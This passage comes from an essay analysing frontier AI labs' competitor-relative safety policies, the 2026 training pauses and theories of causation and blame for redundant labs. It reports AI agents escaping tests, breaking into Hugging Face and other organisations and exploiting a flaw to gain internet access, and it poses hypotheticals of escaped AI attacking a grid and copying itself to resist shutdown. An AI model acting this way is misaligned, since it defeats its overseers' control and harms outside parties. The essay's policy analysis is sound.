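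An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations. If it is clearly ahead, with good evidence that no competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model, it will delay development and deployment as needed. It will do so until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until it is at least as careful as they are. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay anything.

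A model counts as "highly capable" only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost, or if AI research has been automated enough to double the pace of progress. Neither commitment to delay applies to a less capable model, even one that could help a terrorist cause an epidemic.

Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are all within three months of building a highly capable model, and one rival is careless. Anthropic has no clear lead and can't say that all its competitors are careful, so it has made no commitment to delay in this case. Labs are most likely to say in this situation that their own restraint would change nothing. Since April 2026 the policy has stated that Anthropic may pause in other cases too, and Anthropic now says it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. That leaves the decision to the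 company's judgement at the time.

If Anthropic judges that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, and it goes ahead partly because its own share of that risk is small, it must publish a report. The report must cover what Anthropic knows about competitors' capabilities and safeguards, how the comparison affected its assessment, the benefits of continuing, and what it did to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees its mission, must both approve the report.

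OpenAI's rule limits how far it may reduce safeguards, while Anthropic's specifies who must approve a reduction and what they must explain. OpenAI's rule would be easier to enforce for an outsider who could measure safeguards. Anthropic's procedure would expose bad reasoning, but its board could approve a large reduction as long as it explained why.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and the European code

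In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind described some precautions as recommendations to the whole industry, because they would protect society only if all the relevant organisations took them. It added that its own adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Unlike OpenAI, it did not promise to stay more protective than the careless rival.

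In its Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, Meta promised to stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack and Meta could not reduce the risk. On a natural reading, Meta's model would no longer meet that test if a rival had an equally capable one, so the promise could lapse without Meta having to announce anything. OpenAI drew partly on Meta's framework for its own criteria but avoided this problem by using 2021 as the baseline for comparison.

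The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter also allows a company to do less testing if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The company must know the reference model well and have no reasonable grounds to think that model's risks are unacceptable. A reckless rival's model would fail that test, and in most cases the only models a company knows well enough are its own. The comparison therefore lets a company avoid repeating work, but it does not let a company lower its safety standards to match a competitor's.

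### How two labs could lower each other's standards

Suppose labs A and B each block 90 of every 100 dangerous requests, and each has a policy that lets it match the other's level. If both stay at 90 and can measure both levels accurately, neither policy takes effect. If B drops to 80 for reasons of its own, A may drop to 80 as well, and then the process stops. Matching alone brings both labs down to the lowest level either has chosen.

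But if a temporary lapse can trigger the clause, the shared level can keep falling. Suppose a faulty update cuts B's level to 80 for a month, and A relaxes its own to 80. When B repairs the fault, A is at 80, so B's policy lets it stay there too. If a faulty update later takes A to 70, the same thing can happen again. Both labs then end up at 70, letting through three times as many dangerous requests as when they started, though neither ever decided to be less safe than the other.

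If both labs have adopted OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival, and both measure accurately, they cannot take turns lowering their protections, because they cannot each be more protective than the other. Suppose A's level of protection is 90 and B's is 70. A could go down to 71, but B would then have no reason to lower its own, because A would still be more protective.

The requirement fails if the labs misjudge each other. Imagine that each lab reads the other's level as 5 points lower than it really is, and sets its own one point above that reading:

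| Move | What the lab believes | New level |
|---|---|---|
| A | B blocks 85 (really 90) | 86 |
| B | A blocks 81 (really 86) | 82 |
| A | B blocks 77 (really 82) | 78 |
| B | A blocks 73 (really 78) | 74 |

After four moves, A lets through 22 of every 100 dangerous requests and B lets through 26, up from 10 each at the start. Each lab sincerely believes it has been more careful than the other throughout. This is why the requirement to "rigorously confirm" a rival's carelessness matters so much. It is also the hardest requirement to meet, because a lab's defences are partly secret and an outsider cannot easily test them all.

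OpenAI's other conditions would help too. If A had to announce that it was relaxing its safeguards because B blocked only 85, B could show that it blocked 90. The promise not to increase overall risk meaningfully would help only if the labs compared each new level with their starting level. A lab that compared it with the previous month's level could treat each drop as minor.

A fixed minimum works even if the labs misjudge each other. If A had promised never to go below 85, whatever B did, it would have gone to 85 instead of 78 on its second move. B would then have judged A to be at 80 and settled at 81. A's minimum would have kept B near 85 too, though B had made no such promise. Anthropic's plan to maintain its current protections regardless of competitors would have this effect if Anthropic kept to it, and its commitment to copy better safeguards could raise both labs' protections again.

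These numbers are invented, and one percentage can't fully describe real safeguards. Commercial pressure, which the example leaves out, would presumably speed up the fall, while reputation and the fear of lawsuits would slow it.

### August 2026: OpenAI slows down first

The pauses of 2026 came after an accident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

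On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. In this stage of training, models learn from rewards. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run on hold while it trained and tested models on a smaller scale, and it introduced monitoring that uses about a fifth more computing power. According to Fortune (2026), the system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must stop the run.

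A few days earlier, Anthropic had argued in a risk report that a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. In a 31 August post about its alignment and security work, Anthropic announced that it had taken some similar steps, halting outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and pausing some of the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks.

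Anthropic may not have been following OpenAI. It had found that its own models had broken into outside organisations during tests, and it might have paused for that reason whatever OpenAI did. The two pauses also covered different things. Neither company stopped developing models altogether or gave up releasing them, so the episode can't show how a rival would react to a lab that did.

### September: an easy promise to match

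In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September, Amodei called for independent evaluators with access like an employee's, coordination between industry and governments, and international cooperation. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, expressed support. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

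This was the closest any lab came in 2026 to matching another's commitment. The commitment was also easy to make, because a lab can admit evaluators without slowing its training. Altman agreed that the industry should slow down, but his specific promise was about evaluators.

A review at Anthropic shows the limits of outside scrutiny, because the reviewers could see that the company was speeding up but had no power to slow it down. Anthropic invited METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, to look at its internal data and interview its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI itself was probably responsible for much of the difference, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story.

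Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, dissented on 15 September, implying that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down and pointing out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported. Meta had therefore done something Amodei would presumably welcome, while rejecting the case for an industry-wide slowdown. Whether Meta counts as a lab that held back or one that carried on depends on whether one looks at its delays or its public endorsements.

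### The second pause and the rivals' releases

On 20 September a research model in training at OpenAI exploited a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. About a week after the incident, news outlets reported that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, names the model as an example of one the company held back to meet its safety standards.

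OpenAI's rivals kept releasing models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a blog post hostile to Amodei's proposals, counts four Gemini 4 models that Google rolled out between mid-October and 18 November. The last, Gemini 4 Neon, came out on the same day as OpenAI's account of how it was slowing its own releases. Google claimed that Neon led an index of coding agents.

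No lab is known to have matched the 11-day stop or the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, but that doesn't show that rivals took advantage of OpenAI's restraint. A model released two days after a competitor's accident must have finished most of its training well before the accident, so its release date is almost no evidence of how its makers reacted. To find out whether Google sped up, an outsider would need to compare its training schedules from before and after the pause. The pause was so short that Google may not have changed anything.

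OpenAI hadn't stopped competing either. On 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers, and rated it Critical. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the company had used the model to find 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. Selective releases like this one may be safer than general ones. But a rival that saw OpenAI release its most dangerous model so far to customers a month after the pause would have little reason to think it had gained a lead.

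### Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's reply

On 30 November, Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks, which moved the start of training for Anthropic's next model from November to January. He said no particular incident had prompted the delay, and that the company would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 additional staff to safety work. Freedom Bunker reports that the company also put the general release of new frontier models on hold until it got better at detecting misuse, and that it now waits 14 days before letting a new frontier model help with research on its successors, except for safety work.

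This delay was longer than either of OpenAI's pauses in training, and Anthropic's competitors were free to continue during it. Investors don't seem to have minded much, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day, less than two weeks after it went public. But one day's price can't show what a pause costs, because investors were also reacting to the rest of the essay and perhaps to other news. They may also have taken the delay as a sign that the next model would be unusually powerful.

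Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposals a few hours later, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They want common limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve, and labs would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each one. OpenAI presented this as a way to let companies keep building more capable models without penalising those that are careful. It left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do.

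OpenAI did not offer to match Anthropic's six weeks. It pointed to its earlier pause, which it said had set it back against competitors, and added that it had to make such decisions without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards. If OpenAI cannot tell whether its rivals are as careful as it is, it will also struggle to "rigorously confirm" under the marginal-risk clause that one of them is less careful.

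OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next part of a text, alongside other tests as a measure for its limits. Pachocki acknowledges that laboratories' scores are hard to compare, and that perplexity misses improvements from letting models reason step by step. The figures OpenAI published come from its internal code, which outsiders cannot check.

By the beginning of December, there had been two well-documented stops at OpenAI, a narrower pause at Anthropic in August and a delay still in progress. All were short compared with the gap of a few months between leading labs. Still, if the gap is three months, a six-week delay uses up half of it, and the lab in second place could benefit by carrying on as planned. The labs were also reacting to similar accidents and the same public alarm, so when two of them slowed down, either could have done so without the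 other. These cases don't show what the labs would have done in a year without accidents, or what would happen if one stopped for a year, but they do show that a leading lab can slow down while its rivals continue.

### Why the labs don't simply agree

Labs that want to slow down together have to consider competition law. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to produce less, or later, is a classic example. Good intentions are not much of a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the association argued that it could forbid its members to bid against one another on price because such competition would lead to unsafe work, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument.

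Consumers filed an antitrust lawsuit in September 2026, the same month the heads of the biggest labs endorsed a slower pace. The claims in a lawsuit are unproven until a court rules, but they give a company's lawyers a reason to advise against even talking to competitors about training schedules.

A lab that pauses on its own initiative runs much less antitrust risk, because it has made no agreement. Publicly offering to slow down if others do raises the risk. The Federal Trade Commission has brought cases against companies that publicly invited competitors to raise prices together, even when nobody accepted. A court might well treat an offer about safety differently, particularly if it concerned common technical standards, which the law generally treats more leniently than limits on output. But a lab could not count on that. Legislation requiring a slowdown would remove much of the risk,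 because companies obeying a statute have not made an agreement with one another.

However, a law in one country would not bind labs in another. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model can help to develop its successors. If each wait delayed American labs by its full length without delaying Chinese labs, one 90-day wait would use up half of a six-month lead or a quarter of a 12-month lead. Three successive 60-day waits would use up a six-month lead.

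That is a worst case, because during the wait researchers would keep working with older models and the company could still sell the new one. It would lose only the extra speed the new model would have given its researchers. The loss would grow as AI took over more of the research, which is also when Amodei thinks the wait would matter most. How much the wait mattered would depend partly on whether Chinese developers rely on American models or methods, since a delay in America would then slow them down too.

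Smaller companies worry instead that regulation will shut them out. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the video start-up Argil, objected that Amodei's November proposals would lead to rules that only companies with large legal teams could handle, and that the established labs would end up writing them. According to Freedom Bunker, he also complained that Amodei said a lot about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could shut it down.

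A rule that applied only to the most capable models would not directly affect a firm like Argil, and Anthropic itself recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens. The objection is stronger when it comes from a company trying to catch up with the leaders, since the leaders would have helped decide where the threshold lies and what counts as adequate proof of safety. OpenAI concedes part of the point when it argues that competition gives users more choice and limits the concentration of power. But if lawmakers set the threshold high enough to exempt ambitious newcomers, one of them could become the rival that carries on when the leaders slow down.

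## Tests of whether a redundant lab is a cause

The third step of the replacement excuse is that whoever makes no difference to a harm neither causes it nor is to blame for it. The claim about causation is the but-for test used as a defence, since it says the lab did not cause the catastrophe if it would have happened without the lab. The events of 2026 left it unclear whether rivals would carry on, but we will assume for now that they would. Lawyers and philosophers have known since at least the 1950s that but-for reasoning of this kind fails, and they have proposed several tests to replace it.

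A better test has to handle three versions of the attack on a power grid. In each, AI agents from labs A and B break out, and either lab's attack would be enough to black out the grid.

- Simultaneous attacks: both labs' agents get through at 9:00, and the grid fails at once.
- Standby: A's agents launch at 8:00 and black out the grid at 9:00. B's agents would have launched at 8:05 if A's had not, but they saw A's launch and stood down for good.
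- Late arrival: both labs' agents launch at 8:00. A's get through at 9:00 and black out the grid, and B's get through at 9:05 to find it dead.

Most people would say that both labs caused the blackout when the attacks were simultaneous, and that only A caused it in the other two cases. Under the but-for test, neither lab caused it in any of the three cases, because the grid would have failed that morning without A and also without B. Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, calls the test "painfully inadequate" as a general definition, though many legal texts still endorse it.

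The but-for test errs only by missing some causes. If a harm would not have happened without an act, the act is a cause of it, and the main rival tests all keep that rule. They drop the claim that an act is a cause only if the harm would not have happened without it, and the replacement excuse depends on that claim.

### Chains of dependence

The American philosopher David Lewis proposed a fix in his paper *Causation* (1973). For Lewis, one event depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second. An event causes a harm if a chain of events connects them, each depending on the one before. The event can therefore be a cause even if the harm would have happened without it.

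This gives the right answer for standby. Suppose A's agents break in and seize the grid's control computers at 8:30. The break-in depends on the launch at 8:00. The blackout depends on the break-in, because B's agents had already stood down by 8:30 and nothing else would have brought the grid down. The launch therefore caused the blackout, even though there would have been a blackout without it. The reasoning works only if we imagine the break-in failing while everything before it stays the same. If we inferred that the break-in failed because A's agents never launched, B's agents would not have stood down, and they would have caused the blackout instead.

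The chain test fails when B's attack is running later than A's. If any step of A's attack had failed, B's agents would still have brought down the grid at 9:05. The blackout therefore depends on no step that A's agents took, and the test wrongly implies that A is not a cause. The test fails for the same reason when the attacks are simultaneous, although Lewis thought ordinary opinion about such cases too unsettled to count against a theory.

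This gap is serious for AI because a race between labs looks more like late arrival than standby. The lab in second place keeps building after the leader pulls ahead, until the leader's system has done its damage.

### The exact time and manner of a catastrophe

One way to deal with late arrival is to describe the harm more precisely, as with the Monday and Tuesday attacks. If the harm is "the grid fails at 9:00", A passes even the plain but-for test and B does not. Likewise, a lab three months ahead of its rivals would have caused the catastrophe that actually happened, in that month and by that route.

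Lewis considered this move and rejected it because it makes far too many things causes. In his example, someone takes poison on a full stomach. The food slows the poison, so the death comes a little later and in a slightly different way. If "the death" means the death at that exact moment, eating dinner caused it. Suppose an engineer in the grid case notices A's attack and delays it by ten minutes. Without her the grid would have failed at 8:50, so she would count as a cause of the blackout at 9:00. Anyone who slowed a dangerous AI project by a week would likewise be a cause of the disaster that followed, just as much as the lab that ran the project.

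We could describe the event more coarsely, so that a difference of months counts and a difference of minutes doesn't. But then someone has to choose the threshold, and a lab that wants to avoid being called a cause will set it high.

In *Causation as Influence* (2000), Lewis says that one event influences another if a good range of changes to whether, when or how the first happened would have changed whether, when or how the second happened. A chain of influence is enough for causation. If A's agents had got through at 8:50 or 9:03 instead, the grid would have failed at that time, so on this test A caused the blackout. Moving B's arrival from 9:05 to 9:10 would have changed nothing. When the attacks are simultaneous, moving either one earlier moves the blackout earlier, so both labs are causes.

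The account leaves some doubt about whether B is a cause in late arrival. If B's agents had been six minutes quicker, they would have brought the grid down at 8:59. Lewis counts only changes that are not too far from what really happened, but six minutes is not far, and he doesn't say exactly how far is too far. The account also doesn't rule out the engineer as a cause, because the engineer had a large influence on when the grid failed.

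### Necessary to a set that is enough

Under the NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set"), an act is a cause if it belongs to some set of actual conditions that were together enough for the harm but would not have been without it. An act can therefore be a cause even if the harm would have happened without it. The legal scholar Richard Wright developed the test in a 1985 article on tort law, building on H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré's *Causation in the Law* (1959).

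In the simultaneous attacks, A's agents got through and the grid had no backup supply. This set of conditions was enough for a blackout, but the lack of a backup supply alone would not have been. So A is a cause, and B's attack doesn't affect this result because it isn't in the set. The same reasoning makes B a cause.

The test also works for threshold harms, such as the collapse of the emergency phone network when it receives more than 100,000 calls an hour. If each lab's agents place 120,000 calls in an hour, no single call is necessary for the collapse. But any call together with 100,000 others is enough to cause it, and those 100,000 alone are not. Every call is therefore a cause, and so are both labs. If A's agents had placed only 70,000 calls, A would still be a cause, because its calls and 40,000 of B's would be enough, while those 40,000 alone would not. But somebody who called once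 to report a fire would also be a cause. The test identifies who contributed, but not how much responsibility each contributor bears.

Wright's test does not count B as a cause of the blackout when B's attack arrives too late, even though B's agents launched a working attack on an unprotected grid. As Beckers explains it, the test requires conditions that are sufficient in a causal sense, meaning that every condition in the law connecting cause and effect must actually have held. An attack blacks out a grid only if it reaches one that is still working. B's attack never did, whereas every step from A's launch to the blackout took place.

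Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022), in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, show that timing can determine whether a redundant act is a cause. In their example, two factories discharge waste into the lake that supplies a village, and either discharge is enough to overwhelm the water treatment plant. If the loudspeaker factory discharges a few hours before the medicine factory, it alone causes the village to lose its water. If they discharge together, both do, although the medicine factory has done the same thing in each case. Similarly, if two labs took identical risks, the first could be a cause of the catastrophe and the second not, which leaves open whether the second deserves any less blame.

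More strangely, the test could make a lab that quits the race a cause of whatever its rival goes on to do. Suppose that in the late arrival case A's agents never attack, so B's reach a working grid at 9:05 and black it out. B's attack succeeds partly because A's agents have not already brought the grid down. Beckers turned Wright's test into equations, and in that version A's restraint is a link in a complete chain leading to the blackout.

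To avoid this, Beckers counts an act that passes Wright's test as a cause only if the agent had an alternative that would not have led to the harm by the same route or by part of it. A's attack meets this requirement. If A had held back, the blackout would have happened because B's agents got through, which was not part of the route from A's attack. A's restraint does not meet the requirement. Its route to the blackout runs through A's agents not getting through and then B's getting through. If A had attacked, whether A's agents got through would have determined the outcome on its own, and that is already part of the route. So the lab that attacked is a cause and the lab that refrained is not, which is surely right.

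### Changing one thing and holding others still

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of causation in 2001 that many researchers have since adopted or amended. They describe a situation with variables and equations that show how each variable depends on the others. In the late-arrival case, the grid fails if either lab's agents reach it while it still works, and B's agents do so only if they launch and A's have not got there first. We can then set any variable to a new value and work out what follows.

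Halpern and Pearl revised the definition in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it again, and *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) still uses that version. An act, or a group of acts, is a cause of a harm under three conditions:

1. The act and the harm both happened.
2. The harm would not have happened if the act had been different and certain other facts had stayed as they actually were. We may choose which facts to hold still, but we may not change them.
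3. The group contains nothing superfluous, so no smaller part of it would have passed on its own.

In the late arrival case, B's agents never reached a working grid. If we hold that fact fixed and remove A's attack, the grid stays up, so A is a cause. B is not a cause, because no fact we can hold fixed makes the grid's failure depend on B's attack. In the standby case, we hold fixed the fact that B's agents did not attack, and again A alone is a cause.

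If the labs attack simultaneously, removing A's attack does not save the grid, whichever facts we hold fixed, because B's attack is enough to bring it down. Removing both attacks saves the grid, and we have to remove both to do so. The pair is therefore the cause, and each lab is part of it. Halpern is willing to call each part a cause as well. This fits the observation that the two labs together made the difference, although neither did alone.

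Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, argues that this definition sometimes counts too many things as causes. His example about guns can be adapted to labs. Lab A publishes a hacking method that lab B could use to attack the grid, but B never attacks. Lab C then causes a blackout with its own method, but only because B held back. A's publication had nothing to do with the blackout. But if A had not published and B had attacked anyway, B's attack would have failed, C would have stayed out, and the grid would have survived. A's publication and B's restraint therefore together pass all three conditions, which makes A's publication part of a cause. Under the NESS test, A's publication is not a cause, because a published method that nobody uses is not enough for a blackout.

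### When one lab builds only because another does

Labs often say they have to continue because others are continuing. In an extreme version of this, a follower builds a dangerous system exactly when a leader does, and either system is enough to cause a catastrophe. Let D be the leader's decision, X the follower's and Y the catastrophe, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Then X = D, and Y = X or D. In fact both labs build, so all three variables are 1.

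The leader passes the but-for test. If it had not built its system, the follower would not have built one either, and there would have been no catastrophe. The follower fails the test because the leader's system would have been enough to cause the catastrophe.

Under Halpern's three conditions, the follower is neither a cause nor part of one. If we set X to 0, D is still 1, so Y is still 1. Holding D at its actual value doesn't help, since that value is 1. Changing both acts together helped with the simultaneous attacks, and here too Y is 0 if X and D are both 0. But changing D alone already makes Y 0, so X is superfluous and drops out. The follower did the same thing as B in the simultaneous attacks, and fails the test only because it was copying someone else.

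Under the NESS test, the follower is a cause because the set containing only its system was sufficient for the catastrophe, and removing the system leaves that set empty. The follower also meets Beckers's extra requirement, because if it had not built its system, its restraint would have played no part in the catastrophe that the leader's system caused. It is presumably a cause under Lewis's influence account too, since if it had moved faster or built something different, the timing or manner of the catastrophe would have changed.

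| Test | Simultaneous attacks | Standby | Late arrival | Leader and follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for | Neither | Neither | Neither | Leader |
| Lewis's chains (1973) | Neither | A | Neither | Leader |
| Lewis's influence (2000) | Both | A | A, with a doubt about B | Both |
| Wright's NESS test | Both | A | A | Both |
| Halpern and Pearl, 2015 version | Both, as parts of one cause | A | A | Leader |
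| Beckers's revised NESS test | Both | A | A | Both |

The strongest objection to Halpern's verdict comes from the philosophers Rosenberg and Glymour, in a review of his book *Actual Causality*. In their example, a gang leader orders his obedient gang to join him in a murder, and they all shoot the victim at the same moment. Any one bullet would have killed him. Under Halpern's definition, the leader is the only cause of the death. Rosenberg and Glymour call this "a morally intolerable result" and would reject any theory that yields it, unless someone finds a plausible general principle that separates responsibility from causation. Halpern told them he accepts the verdict.

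They concede that he is right about machines. If one faulty part makes a second part fail, and either failure would ruin the output, a mechanic should replace the first part. They also consider a less obedient follower, which copies the leader only 70 percent of the time. When it copies the leader, it is not a cause, as before. In the other 30 percent of cases, it builds nothing and the leader causes the catastrophe alone. So the chance that the follower's conduct was a cause is zero, even though it was free to refuse.

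Halpern also considers requiring that the situation we imagine be at least as normal as the real one. Rosenberg and Glymour could not get a clear verdict on the gang member from this requirement, partly because it is hard to say what is normal in a murder. They also argue that with this requirement, the definition no longer handles late arrival correctly. To show that A was a cause, we have to imagine B's agents launching a working attack and then failing for no reason, which is not normal.

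Beckers uses the gang example to argue that Halpern's definition is a poor basis for responsibility and that the revised NESS test is a better one. For AI labs, Halpern's definition is the right one for finding which lab's exit would end the race, because stopping the follower would achieve nothing. The revised NESS test is better for finding who brought about the catastrophe, because there is no reason to leave out a lab whose system was enough to cause it. If copying a rival were enough to stop a lab from being a cause, every lab would have a motive to say it was the one that copied.

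Followers are also rarely as idle as the one in these equations. Suppose lab A starts a dangerous project in January, and lab B starts one in February because A did. In March, A continues its project only because B has joined. Without B, A would have stopped and there would have been no catastrophe in this case, so B is a cause under every test in the table. If competition does spur labs on, as their leaders complain, real followers are more like B.

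### Responsible without being a cause

Beckers holds that causing a harm is necessary but not sufficient for responsibility, because the agent's beliefs also matter. Some earlier theorists hold an agent responsible only if she believed she could have made the harm less likely. Suppose each of ten soldiers in a firing squad is certain that the others will shoot. None of them thinks that lowering his rifle would help the prisoner, so on this view none is responsible for the death. Beckers finds this unacceptable and adds a second duty. Agents who cannot make the harm less likely should make it less likely that they cause it, provided that this does not make the harm more likely.

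A lab that is sure its rivals would cause the same catastrophe is in the soldier's position. On this view, it is still responsible if it goes ahead and its system does the damage. It would not be responsible if it believed that stopping would raise the total risk. Anthropic makes that argument against pausing alone, and it differs from the excuse that a rival would have caused the catastrophe anyway.

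In *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It* (2004), Carolina Sartorio goes further and denies that responsibility requires causation. She imagines a leak at a chemical plant, which will explode unless two workers in separate rooms press their buttons at the same moment. The workers cannot communicate, but both know what they are supposed to do. Each decides to keep reading a magazine, and the plant explodes. In a second version, a machine is supposed to press one of the buttons, but that button jams. The only worker doesn't know this and keeps reading.

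Sartorio argues that the lone worker did not cause the explosion, because with the other button jammed, pressing hers would have prevented nothing. What a worker's failure causes doesn't depend on whether a person or a machine failed in the other room, so neither of the two careless workers caused the explosion either. Sartorio still holds them responsible for it, since otherwise each would be excused because the other had also behaved badly, even though their failures together led to the disaster. The lone worker is responsible only for not trying, because the other button jammed through ordinary bad luck, which happened to work in her favor.

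The argument's weak point is the claim that the lone worker caused nothing. Her failure to press was enough for the explosion, so she is a cause under Wright's test and Beckers's, and part of a cause under Halpern's. Sartorio replies that if the worker's failure counts despite the jammed button, almost any failure to act will count as a cause of anything. In Sartorio's example, a friend's plant died in Argentina. Sartorio had not carried an umbrella to work in Wisconsin, and a man named Larry was not disposed to fly out and water the plant if she did. The plant would have lived if both facts had been different, so her failure to carry an umbrella would count as a cause of its death. Defenders of the formal tests can leave Larry out of their equations, but then the verdict depends on which variables they choose to include.

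If neither worker's failure to press a button caused the explosion, something else about the buttons must have. Sartorio suggests it was their failure to press both at once, which occurs whenever at least one of them doesn't press. The explosion would have happened in exactly those circumstances. This leads to a replacement principle, on which if we are responsible for an outcome, it is because we are responsible for something that caused it. That cause may be what several people together did or failed to do.

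Sartorio (2023), in *A good cause*, extends the argument to actions. A trolley is heading for a trapped man but will derail at a break in the main track unless someone intervenes. One villain switches it to a side track that rejoins the main track before reaching the man. At the same moment another villain, unaware of the first, repairs the break. The man dies, and he would also have died if only one of them had acted. Sartorio argues that their contributions cancelled each other out, so the cause of death was the fact that one or the other acted, and both can be responsible for that fact. The argument need not cover firing squads, where each soldier's bullet reaches the victim and so each soldier makes a contribution.

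The same distinction applies to labs. If both labs' agents attack the grid at once, an attack connects each lab to the blackout, so there is no need for a joint cause. Sartorio's argument matters more when labs fail to prevent harm. Suppose an escaped AI system has copied itself onto the computers of labs A and B, and each copy can restore the other, so that only shutting down both at once would end it. If both labs decide that a shutdown would cost too much, each can truthfully say that shutting down its own copy would have achieved nothing. On Sartorio's view, both are responsible for what the system does next, even if neither lab's inaction was a cause. But if B had tried to shut down its copy and the switch had jammed, A would be responsible only for not trying. The argument also assumes that both labs behaved wrongly, so a lab with a good reason to leave its copy running could accept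 it and still deny responsibility.

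## Dividing responsibility among several labs

If several labs are each a cause of one catastrophe, we can still ask how much responsibility each bears. A lab that can't deny being a cause might say it deserves only a fifth of the blame because four others did the same. Computer scientists and philosophers have proposed several ways to quantify responsibility, but they disagree about what the number measures, and some doubt that responsibility can be divided at all.

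### How far a lab was from being decisive

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a degree of responsibility between 0 and 1. An agent who did not cause the harm has degree 0, and one who did has degree 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the harm depended on that agent. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before a given supporter's vote became decisive, so each supporter has degree 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each supporter has degree 1.

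Suppose five labs all build dangerous systems and a catastrophe follows. If any one system was enough, four labs would have to stop before the fifth became decisive, so each lab's degree of responsibility is 1/5. If it took three systems, two other labs would have to stop before a given lab became decisive, so each has degree 1/3. If it took all five, any lab could have prevented the catastrophe by stopping, so each has degree 1.

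The five labs' numbers add up to 1 in the first case, 5/3 in the second and 5 in the third, so they are not shares of a whole. Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. The measure is a graded version of the but-for test and shares some of its leniency towards redundant labs. If a sixth reckless lab joins five that are each enough for the catastrophe, each of the five labs' degree drops from 1/5 to 1/6.

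The degree of responsibility also depends on how we model the situation. Chockler and Halpern note that if we treat the other ten voters in the 11–0 election as a single block, each supporter's degree rises from 1/6 to 1/2. Similarly, a lab with four equally dangerous rivals has degree 1/5 if we count the rivals separately, but 1/2 if we group them together. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) considers this dependence on the model an advantage, because people then have to argue about which model describes the world better. Counting labs separately seems reasonable when they are separate companies that make separate decisions, but it is less clear how to count two labs with the same owner.

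The measure also ignores the size of each contribution. Chockler and Halpern imagine that one person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on a porch that can bear 999, and another dumps 100. They give each person degree 1/2 and propose adding weights, so that the one who dumped more bears more responsibility. But by their own definition both people have degree 1, since the porch would have survived without either load, and adding weights would not change this. Similarly, if lab A's agents place 70,000 calls and lab B's place 60,000 on the emergency phone network that collapses above 100,000, both labs have degree 1.

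### Shares that add up to a total

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation, does give each agent a share. To calculate it, imagine the agents joining one at a time, in every possible order. An agent's share is the amount it adds when it joins, averaged over all the orders. Suppose there are five labs. If any one of them is enough for a catastrophe, the first to join makes it happen. If it takes three, the third does, and if it takes all five, the fifth does. Each lab is in each position in one-fifth of the orders, so its share is 1/5 in every case.

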